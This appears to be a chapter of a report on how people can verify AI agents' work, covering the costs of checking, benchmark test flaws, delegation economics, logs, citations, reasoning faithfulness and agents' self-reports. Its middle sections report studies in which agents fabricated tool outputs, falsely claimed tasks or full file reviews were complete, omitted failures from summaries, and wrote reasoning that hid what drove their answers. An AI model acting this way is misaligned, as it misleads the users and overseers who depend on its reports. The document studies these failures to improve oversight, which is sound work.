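### Seven kinds of check

The table ranks checks roughly from cheap to expensive, counting only what each use costs.

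| Kind of check | Example | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A program verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language | Computing time |
| Comparison with a known original | Software compares a rebuilt video game with the finished program | Computing time |
| Tests | A programmer runs a set of tests on changed code | Computing time, plus a look at any failures |
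| Tracing to a source | A lawyer opens clause 8.2 to confirm a quotation | Minutes per claim |
| Redoing the work | An accountant adds up a ledger again | About as long as the original work |
| Expert opinion | A senior lawyer judges whether an indemnity is tolerable | Hours of expensive time, more if experts disagree |
| Waiting for the outcome | A company finds out whether a liability cap was high enough | Months or years, and any harm has already happened |

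Very little office work can be checked by a program the way a mathematical proof can. A proof checker saves a mathematician from reading a long proof, but she still has to confirm that the program checked the theorem she meant.

Checking work against an original is also rare in offices, but it suits agents very well where an original exists. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* reported in October 2026 that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs. Volunteer teams used to spend years on one game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that agents do well at this because software can check the result against the original, so an agent can keep trying without anyone looking at its failures. The same check works when the new version should be better than the old one. Cognition's *FrontierCode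 2.0* (2026) quotes a task that asks for a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. A hidden program compares the replacement's answers with NetworkX's and requires the replacement to be at least 5,000 times as fast.

Tracing one claim is quick, but the time adds up over a hundred. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. He also notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

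Asking an expert to judge work is often quicker than redoing it, but the result is less conclusive. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found in *GDPval* that experts comparing an AI's work with a professional's agreed with one another only 71% of the time. A company that wants a dependable verdict may have to pay for several opinions.

Checks that are quick to run can take a long time to build. Wei notes that an answer key makes a maths problem trivial to check, but somebody has to solve the problem first. The programmers who wrote tasks for Cognition's benchmark spent more than 40 hours on each. If a legal department spent 40 hours building an automatic check that saved 100 minutes per contract, it would recover the time after 24 contracts. Building such a check makes sense for standard confidentiality agreements but not for a merger.

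### Does easy checking lead to automation?

Wei argued in 2025 that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls the "verifier's law". He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The tasks best suited to training have an agreed right answer and a check that takes seconds, runs on many answers at once, tracks quality closely and can rank answers. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in the same year that more verifiable jobs are more open to automation. To practise a task through reinforcement learning, he says, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each.

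Some benchmark results fit the claim. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that seven models scored between 82% and 93% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where automatic tests decide whether an agent has completed a command-line task. The same models scored between 42% and 53% on FrontierCode 1.1, which also assesses whether the code is good enough for a real project.

But the same seven models scored between 8% and 58% on Terminal-Bench 4, which also has automatic checks. Five of them did worse there than on FrontierCode 1.1. The scoring systems differ, so a gap of a few points means little, but the gap was over 20 points for four models. The tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 are harder. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes another hard test that is easy to check. Researchers at Berkeley deleted the central code from 48 published computer science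 projects, asked agents to write something better, and compared the results with the deleted code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed only 28 of the 48 tasks.

These results don't refute Wei, because he gives no date by which AI will solve the checkable tasks, and anyone can say that a task AI hasn't solved is unsolvable. It would be easier to test a claim that when two tasks are equally hard, agents first master the one that is easier to check, but researchers would need a separate measure of difficulty.

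Some of the progress that the verifier's law seems to explain may be a result of spending. Willison (2026) quotes a later comment in which Karpathy says coding has progressed rapidly because tests provide a clear reward, and because coding is worth more to business customers, so AI companies assign more of their staff to it.

Early chatbots don't fit the training argument well, since Karpathy considers writing much harder to grade than code. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) suggest instead that chat, images and short pieces of code succeeded early because a person can check them in seconds. These quick checks help customers use a model, whereas the automatic checks in the training argument help developers train it. A long contract memo can't be checked automatically or by a person in seconds, so both arguments imply that agents will take over such work late.

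### What a passed test proves

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent gets the code and a description of the problem, and its fix is checked with hidden tests. For over a year, the benchmark was the standard measure of coding ability. It shows how a check that is easy to run can still accept wrong fixes and reject correct ones.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether the tests passed poor work. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know who or what had written each change. They would have accepted only 68% of the human changes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that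 passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a rejected change. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. But the tests were too weak to show whether a maintainer would want the code, and that finding doesn't depend on how new the models were.

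OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mostly found the opposite fault, tests that rejected correct work. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests covered three.

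That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, a perfect agent would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the tests may have caused most of the remaining failures.

METR had found valid work among the rejected changes for only one of 27 problems it examined. Much of the difference from OpenAI's result comes from the samples. OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, which is where faulty tests would show up. METR used a wider range of problems and included some weaker models, whose changes were often rightly rejected.

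A model can also pass a test by using memorized material. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions, which were public and had entered the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the problem description left out, and GPT-5.2 supplied it from memorized release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed".

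Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built FrontierCode to measure what such tests miss. It measures whether a maintainer would merge the change into the project (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, hidden tests check what the code does, and criteria written by maintainers also cover style and the project's conventions.

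FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the agent should fix both. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Cognition reports that Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at launch, scored 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

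These scores are not merge rates, because a change that passes every essential criterion can still lose points on others. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes must therefore have passed the essential criteria, and probably more did. Cognition has a commercial interest in showing that coding is unsolved, but it also published a poor result for its own model, SWE-2, whose score fell from 50.0% on version 1.1 to 23.9%.

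The maintainers' criteria can be wrong too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, partly because reviewers found overlooked problems in the original. In one case, an AI agent auditing the benchmark found a security hole in code that the project had already merged after careful human review.

### When delegation saves time

The cost of checking can decide whether an agent is worth using at all. Patwardhan and colleagues give a formula for a person who lets an agent try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough:

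expected time = agent time + review time + (1 − success rate) × human time

Suppose a contract file takes a lawyer 400 minutes by hand. The agent takes 10 minutes and succeeds 60% of the time, and she needs 100 minutes to review its memo. The expected time is 10 + 100 + 0.4 × 400, or 270 minutes, so she saves 130. If the review takes 250 minutes, the total is 420 and she would have been faster alone. Delegation saves time only if:

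agent time + review time < success rate × human time

In this example, she gains nothing once the review takes 230 minutes.

These numbers are close to real ones. For 220 GDPval tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review an AI's work. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, taking about 4.5 minutes per task, and experts preferred its work to the human's 39% of the time. The last three rows of the table show what happens if the reviewer finds only 70% of the failures.

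| | Contract file | GDPval averages, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 400 min | 404 min |
| Agent time | 10 min | 4.5 min |
| Review time | 100 min | 109 min |
| Success rate | 60% | 39% |
| Expected time if review finds every failure | 270 min | 360 min |
| Expected time if review finds 70% | 222 min | 286 min |
| Share of work with an undetected failure | 12% | 18% |
| Cost per undetected failure at which delegation stops paying | 1,480 min | 645 min |

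With perfect review, GPT-5 made the work 1.12 times as fast. Even an agent that never failed would have made it only 3.6 times as fast, because the professional would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result. Halving GPT-5's working time would have saved about two minutes per task, while halving the review time would have saved almost an hour.

The GDPval calculation understates the agent's performance in one respect, because it counts every result that experts didn't prefer to the human's as a failure, including ties. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but weaker, and rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. If a professional redid only the bad or catastrophic work, she would redo at most 18% of the tasks and average about 185 minutes per task, less than half the time it takes by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out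 the time a supervisor would spend checking a human's work, which makes delegating to the agent look worse than it is.

She could also run the agent again instead of doing the task herself. If she kept doing this until a memo passed, the expected time would be (agent time + review time) ÷ success rate, or 183 minutes for the contract file. This formula assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. If an agent always fails on the same contracts, like Agent A in the earlier example, she would never get a passing memo for those contracts. Even when attempts are independent, a weak agent isn't worth rerunning. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its GDPval comparisons, and repeated attempts with it would have taken more than twice as long as working by hand.

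### When the reviewer misses errors

In the table, a less careful review cuts the expected time for the delegated contract file from 270 to 222 minutes, because the lawyer doesn't redo the bad memos she fails to spot. A manager who measured only hours would conclude that the department had become more efficient, even though 12% of its files went out with an undetected error.

Delegation now saves 178 minutes per file. Dividing this by 12% gives about 1,480 minutes, or 25 hours, as the most time the department can lose to an undetected error before it would do better by hand. This assumes that the lawyer makes no errors. If she got 5% of files wrong by hand, and the same share of those she redid, the limit would rise to about 2,120 minutes.

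At GDPval's average wage of roughly $54 an hour, 1,480 minutes is worth about $1,300. A missed notice period on a cheap subscription may cost less than that. But an error that cost the company $180,000, the amount the misread term hid in the earlier example, would wipe out the savings on hundreds of files, even at a lawyer's higher rates. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The experts considered about 3% of GPT-5's losing results catastrophic, for instance for giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

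### Why a rational employee may check too little

The employee who decides how carefully to check doesn't usually pay for the errors she misses. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model what she will do if she weighs her own costs and benefits correctly. She chooses the probability d of delegating a task and how much effort to spend checking the result. Her chance of success is:

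success = (1 − d) × W + d × A + d × (1 − A) × F × W

W and A are the success rates of the worker and the agent, and F is the detection rate, the share of the agent's errors that she finds. The three terms cover work she does by hand, work the agent gets right, and agent errors that she finds and then redoes correctly. F rises with her effort, but each extra hour of checking finds fewer errors than the last. The cost is:

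cost = (1 − d) × (cost by hand) + d × [agent cost + checking cost + (1 − A) × F × (cost by hand)]

This formula matches the GDPval formula if she always delegates and finds every error. If she finds 70% of errors, it gives the 222 minutes in the contract example.

The worker's payoff is her benefit from successes, minus her loss from failures, minus this cost. The employer's payoff has the same form, but the employer gives more weight to success and failure and less to the worker's effort. The table applies the numbers from the paper's illustration to two workers who are equally good and equally fast by hand, but one is poor at finding an agent's errors and the other is good at it. Each worker chooses what is best for her. Payoffs are in arbitrary units.

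| | Either worker, by hand | Poor checker, delegates without checking | Good checker, delegates and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Worker's payoff | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Employer's payoff | 6.8 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

The poor checker gains by accepting whatever the agent produces, because checking would take more effort than it is worth to her. Her employer would prefer her to do the work by hand. The good checker benefits both herself and her employer, but she finds 58% of the agent's errors, while her employer would like her to make the greatest possible effort and find 67%. Neither worker is lazy or too trusting, so psychological causes would weaken checking further.

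In the model, a small improvement in the agent, or in the worker's ability to check, can move her from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. This is because, for a given level of checking, her payoff rises or falls in a straight line as she delegates more, so if delegating one file is worthwhile, so is delegating all of them. She then checks only if the first bit of effort finds enough errors to justify it. The change from not checking to checking is more gradual, because the best amount of checking grows from zero.

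An improvement can hurt the employer if it makes a worker suddenly switch to delegation. With the same numbers, a worker who is faster by hand switches once she becomes a slightly better checker. Her success rate drops from 75% to 74%, which leaves the employer a little worse off. Huang and colleagues find that a better agent can have the same effect, by tempting people who check badly to stop working by hand.

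These results depend on assumptions that the paper doesn't test in a workplace. In the basic model, every task is equally hard, the worker knows the agent's true success rate, and the employer sees only results. A real lawyer would probably delegate the easy files and keep the hard ones, which would make the change more gradual. Huang and colleagues show that the change is also more gradual if delegation becomes increasingly costly as workers delegate more. If an employer can observe checking and pay for it, workers check more.

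Huang and colleagues also fit the model to a clinician who read chest X-rays for 38 patients with and without an AI's predictions. The clinician alone got 17 cases (44.7%) completely right, the AI alone got 14 (36.8%), and the two together got 15 (39.5%). Working with the AI took about a third less time but appeared to lower quality. The model puts the clinician's detection rate at only 9%, but that estimate rests on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the two together. The researchers present this as an example of how to use data in the model, not as evidence for it.

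### Cheap work and expensive checks

Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They expect the cost of automating a task to fall exponentially as computing gets cheaper and models absorb more knowledge. The cost of verifying the results should fall much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience. Together, the two costs divide work into four zones, illustrated here with examples from a legal department.

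| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: extracting renewal dates | Runaway risk zone: confirming that thousands of old contracts contain no hidden liabilities |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone: negotiating a price in person | Pure tacit zone: choosing a partner for a ten-year venture |

As automation gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. If checking doesn't keep up, more of them end up in the runaway risk zone, where an agent's work looks plausible but costs too much to check. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies will use such work anyway. A company that skips the check gets the savings at once, while customers, suppliers or the public may bear much of the harm later. This puts pressure on its competitors to skip the check too.

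They also expect a shortage of people who can check the work. Junior lawyers learn to recognise a bad indemnity clause by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. If agents do the routine reading, fewer juniors will gain the experience that senior reviewers need. Senior lawyers who write down what they know to train an agent may weaken their own position.

The GDPval figures fit the first part of this argument, since GPT-5's working time was already negligible compared with the review time. But they were measured at a single point in time, so they can't show how fast review is getting cheaper. The prediction of a widening gap depends on human time keeping verification expensive. The rebuilt video games are an exception, because software checks them. A legal department could likewise move some work out of the risk zone by requiring a quoted clause for every claim. Patwardhan and colleagues also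 expect professionals to review faster as they get used to an agent.

Other assumptions are equally uncertain. Companies will use unchecked work less readily if courts or customers make them pay for the harm it causes. Juniors may find other ways to learn, and Catalini and colleagues suggest that simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience. They think companies and governments can avoid the bad outcome by investing in verification. The model shows which two costs matter, but someone would have to track both for each task to know whether the risk zone is growing.

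### The cost of saying what is wanted

Even a free and perfect check would leave the person with work to do. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, divides human effort into specifying the task, checking the result, correcting errors and splitting the task into suitable pieces:

human effort = (specifying + checking + correcting + splitting) × number of decisions

Each term in brackets is the average effort per decision. The effort of specifying depends on novelty, which is the share of decisions on which the agent can't predict what the person wants. If a contract file involves 200 decisions and the agent can infer the company's preference on 90% of them, the lawyer has to settle the other 20 herself. She would learn from a perfect check that the agent had guessed wrong about an unusual clause, but not which clause the company prefers.

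In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel. With an ordinary agent, the person spends 0.84 units of effort per decision. With a more accurate agent that corrects most of its own errors, she spends 0.36, including 0.30 on specifying. The better agent cuts her effort by more than half, but her effort still doubles when the task doubles in size. Liang acknowledges that the simulations only work out what the model's assumptions imply and don't prove the model.

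GDPval provides some evidence that detailed instructions help. Its normal instructions tell the agent where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Their formula doesn't include the time it takes to write the full instructions. In the contract example, delegation saves 130 minutes if the review is perfect, so a lawyer who spends more than 130 minutes briefing the agent would save time by reviewing the contract herself.

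People also realize some of what they want only when they see the result. Liang gives the example of asking an agent to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. The goal seems complete and easy to check, but the owner may object if the app is legally doubtful or likely to collapse after six months. Some of Mollick's corrections to his literature course may have reflected preferences he discovered this way.

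The weakest assumption in Liang's model is that decisions are separate and that the share of novel ones stays constant. One instruction can settle many decisions, as when a lawyer tells the agent that the company is the buyer. An agent that learned from each answer while it worked would need fewer answers over time, and Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail. A playbook already reduces the effort across many similar contracts, because the department decides only once which liability caps it accepts. The lawyers then work mostly on clauses that the playbook doesn't cover, where they have no written standard to check the agent against.

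## What a reviewer can see of an agent's work

A lawyer with no written standard to apply can still look at how the agent reached its answer. She may have four kinds of record: a log of the agent's actions, links from the memo's claims to their sources, the reasoning the agent wrote as it worked, and its own summary of the job. The memo that gave a contract's term as one year was wrong because the agent overlooked the clause that makes the main agreement prevail over the order form. Her chance of noticing that error would differ from one kind of record to another.

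### The log of actions

An action log lists each tool call, with what the agent sent and what came back. The lawyer can use it to see whether the agent opened the data annex, which supplier it searched for in the contract store, and whether it emailed anyone. The log doesn't record how the agent interpreted the text, so the log for the faulty memo might show only that the agent opened the page containing the clause it overlooked.

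A log of an agent's actions is good evidence only if it comes from the software that carries out the tool calls. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents under pressure, GLM 5.3 FlashX had to return an Amazon order. After login errors, it made up tool outputs and return numbers and reported success. A model listing its actions from memory could make up entries in the same way.

Most of an agent's log is irrelevant to the result. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web agents, which averaged 12 steps. A reviewer needed only about three steps to trace the answer, and the rest were page loads, abandoned searches and failed clicks. Longer jobs leave far more to read. In *Atlas* (2026), 28 research runs each produced an average of 170 items in 84 minutes. At half a minute per item, looking through them would take about as long as the run itself.

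People also misread logs. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered specific questions about what an agent had done. They got 80% right with a standard log viewer and 93% with a redesigned one. The study was tiny, but its participants knew what to look for, which made their task easier than a lawyer's search for an unknown mistake.

A reviewer who reads the records carefully may still be unable to tell whether an agent's claims about its work were true. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, collected 395 claims that coding agents had made about their work and then admitted were wrong or unsupported. For 56 of them (14%), the researchers could not establish from the records what state the work had been in.

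### Links from claims to sources

Suppose the memo gives the contract's length as one year and links to the order form. The lawyer follows the link and finds "one year" in the form, but the claim is still wrong because a clause in another document overrides the form. A link lets her confirm that a passage exists and, read on its own, supports the claim. It doesn't show whether the agent looked for passages that contradict the claim. If the memo also claims that the file contains no other unusual terms, there is no passage to link to.

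Many of the citations that agents provide are inaccurate. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) audited AI search engines and deep research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations, and found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark with better results, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The audits used different questions and systems, so the gap between their results is weak evidence of progress.

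The 2026 study checked whether cited web addresses had ever existed, and found that systems had fabricated 3% to 13% of them. If each link in a memo carried that risk independently, a memo with 20 links would have a 46% to 94% chance of at least one fabricated address. A reviewer can detect a dead link by opening it. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a subtler error, in which OpenAI's agent cited a real paper and summarised its method correctly but named an author who had not worked on it.

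A working link can also open a different view of a page from the one the agent used. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and the agent searched the neighbouring city of Highland Park. Someone who follows an ordinary link may land on the site's default page, without the agent's location and filters, and have to rebuild the search to find the mistake. Similarly, if the agent had searched only last year's deals in the department's contract store, a link to the store would not show that.

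When several agents share a job, a claim may pass through other documents before it reaches the final report. The annotators in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compare sentences in a finished report with a planning agent's plan, research agents' notes and a list of verified web addresses. A sentence can match a note that misstates its source, so a lawyer reviewing a report on a contract, for example, needs a link to the contract itself.

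Quotations are easier to check in contract review than in web research because the department holds the documents. Simple software can search them for every quotation in the memo and flag any that don't appear. The lawyer can then spend her time checking whether the agent understood the quoted clauses correctly.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If the contract agent had written "the order form gives one year, so the total is $90,000", the lawyer would have seen that it never considered which document prevails. She could then have checked that point in the contract without trusting anything else the agent wrote.

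Reasoning that looks sound is harder to use, because the model may have reached its answer some other way. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked for cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

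*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often 16 newer models needed a written step to reach the same answer. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six kinds of task, but only 24% on medical questions.

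The low figures come from judging the mood of film reviews and solving school maths problems, which a strong model can often do without writing out any steps. They mean that a lawyer who finds every step convincing hasn't necessarily checked what produced the conclusion. They don't show that the reasoning was false, or that models would need so few steps to review a contract.

Newer models are not steadily improving in this respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports slightly more unfaithful thinking than in Claude Opus 5 but less than in Mythos 5. Anthropic calls thinking unfaithful if it would surprise, in some important way, someone who had seen only the model's reply. The reasoning can therefore contain something important that the memo leaves out, so a reviewer has good reason to search the reasoning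 for doubts and assumptions.

### The agent's own summary

Reviewers are most likely to read the summary, since it is short and comes with the finished work, but it is the weakest evidence of the four. In *AgentDecept*, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota during an email clean-up and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a Spotify playlist but abandoned the removals the user had also requested. It reported the additions, didn't mention the removals and marked the task complete.

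An agent can also overstate real work. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a database had missing tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist, but its new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user found out after restarting the server and getting the same errors. Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time, excluding the time users spent reading and thinking between messages.

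Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaiming, a failure that matters in contract review. They gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as checking mathematical proofs or deciding whether payment software was ready for release. Every model could hold all the files in its working memory at once. They told the agent to report how it had scoped its review, then used the log to check which files it had read. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the log.

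Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the reader, mostly by claiming full coverage and otherwise by not mentioning the gap. Agents falsely claimed a full review in 409 runs and touched every file in 366. A claim of full review was therefore true at most 47% of the time, assuming agents made that claim in all 366 complete runs. Agents that made the false claim missed defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

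Other measurements give very different rates. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) counted how often the agent reported success on tasks it had failed in AppWorld, a benchmark of jobs in everyday apps. Anthropic's automated check of training episodes flags only clear contradictions between the final report and the work.

| Study | What counted as a false report | How often |
|---|---|---|
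| Anthropic | Report clearly contradicts the work | 0.18% of training episodes (Mythos 5.1) |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37% of 435 reports on real coding work |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of full review, or silence about unread files | 55% of 1,140 file reviews |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Agent reports success | 76% of failed AppWorld tasks, for agents that signal completion |

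Much of the spread comes from what each study counted. Anthropic's strict check misses borderline cases by design, so its 0.18% is closer to a minimum. That figure is more useful for comparing models; Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0.59% on the same kinds of task. The AppWorld figure covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often a report of success is wrong. The study by Smyth and colleagues is the most relevant for a lawyer who wants to know whether an agent read the whole file, though it tested neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6 Astra.

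Results for a single model can differ just as much. In June, Anthropic showed models records of coding sessions that had gone wrong and asked for a summary. Earlier Claude models left out the problems more than half the time. Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, reports that Claude Fable 5 left them out 4.6% of the time. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, however, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs. Anthropic's sessions were short and contained obvious signs of failure, such as failed tests, whereas an unread file produces no error message. Agents may now be honest about failures they can easily see but still be careless about work they skipped.

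Asking an agent directly can reveal what its report left out. In another of Anthropic's tests, models came across leaked information they weren't supposed to have. Mythos 5 left this out of about a quarter of its reports even when instructed to include it, but Claude models admitted it in the vast majority of cases when someone asked afterwards. The lawyer should ask a neutral question, such as "Which files did you not open?", because agents sometimes give in when someone complains about correct work.

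She can get a better answer from the log. A short program can use it to find the files in the folder that the agent didn't open and list them at the top of the memo. Yang and colleagues built a more ambitious checker, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The researchers built the checker around their own categories of error and decided which reports were faulty, so it may do less well elsewhere.

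### When explanations make wrong answers more convincing

A fuller explanation from an agent can make a reviewer worse at rejecting its mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight two-choice questions with an AI's help. The AI was wrong half the time. Its answers came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

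The last two columns of the table give the share of questions people would get right if the AI were right 50% or 90% of the time. The 90% column assumes people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI.

| What people saw | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | People right, AI 50% accurate | People right, AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
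| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources are more useful to a reviewer because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, from 78.2% to 68.2%.

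Explanations still help in some settings. With a 90% accurate AI, people who saw both explanations and sources would get the most answers right. People who saw only sources would accept about 0.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but reject about six more correct ones. Leaving out the explanation would therefore be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may well be true of a clause that exposes the company to unlimited liability, but probably not of a wrong date on a cover letter.

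Sources also helped less than they could have because 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that users treat the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, so bad links could mislead people who never open them.

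Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves. One answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Agreement with wrong answers was 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The faulty contract memo contained no such contradiction. Its error, the overlooked clause, was an omission, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for readers to detect in a model's reasoning.

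Seeing an agent's reasoning can lead reviewers to give too little weight to what they know themselves. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that the AI lacked, and the researchers told them so. Seeing the AI's reasoning still raised their agreement with it from 77.3% to about 81%, whether the reasoning was brief or extensive. A lawyer who knows that the company plans to drop a supplier next year might discount that fact after reading an agent's well-argued case for a three-year contract with the supplier.

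Some designs avoid this problem by giving reviewers material to judge for themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts that an AI was unsure about. Showing them only the evidence and search results helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's verdict or explanation helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people identified errors in an AI's plan and draft most accurately when prompted to consider its assumptions. "What if" prompts did worse than no prompt, so making people think harder is not enough.

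### What records cost

Few people will read a long log, so developers build tools to shorten it. Zhang and colleagues' tool picks out the web pages an answer depends on and reopens them with the agent's filters in place. In a test with 14 people, it cut the average time for a correct check from 168 to 130 seconds. When the agent was wrong, people found the right answer 68% of the time with the tool and 61% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The tool also missed about 14% of the relevant pages, and a reviewer wouldn't know which ones.

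Making an agent's work easier to read can give reviewers false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that linked a checklist of requirements to the agent's steps. People found errors faster but were more often confident when they were wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers faster with supporting material written by an AI than with the full document, but they trusted the AI more and accepted more of its answers.

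An agent's summary of its own work may also repeat its mistakes. If the agent overlooked a clause while writing the memo, its summary will probably leave the clause out too. A different model may catch the omission, but the reviewer still needs a way to trace the summary back to the log. *Transect* (2026) turns long records into reports that link each finding to its place in the original. But too many links can get in the way. Users of *PaperTrail* (2026), which matches claims to evidence in research papers, valued the checks but complained that the screen was cluttered and showed only a line or two at a time.

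Automated reading also costs money. OpenAI monitors all the tool-using work that GPT-6 Astra does for outside customers, and describes the computing cost as significant. This monitoring is meant to detect misaligned behaviour, so a company would have to pay separately to check whether a memo is right.

Detailed logs also create a confidentiality problem. A log that stores everything the agent read contains a second copy of the contract, and perhaps privileged legal advice, personal data or a password from an unrelated file. More people may have access to the log than to the original folder, including staff at the software supplier. The department can reduce the risk by recording document versions and clause numbers instead of full text, but then it must keep the originals so that reviewers can look up the references.

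### What someone needs months later

Suppose the supplier sends a second invoice for $90,000 a year after the company signed, and a new lawyer has to find out why the memo gave a term of one year. Running the agent again won't tell her, because it may give a different result and the department may have switched models. Asking it to explain won't help either. Without a record of the job, it can only produce a plausible new account. Whatever the law requires, she needs answers to these questions:

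| Question | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| What was the task? | The request, any later instructions and the playbook as it stood that day |
| What did the agent see? | The exact document versions, plus its search terms, filters and results |
| What did it miss? | Files it didn't open and tool calls that failed |
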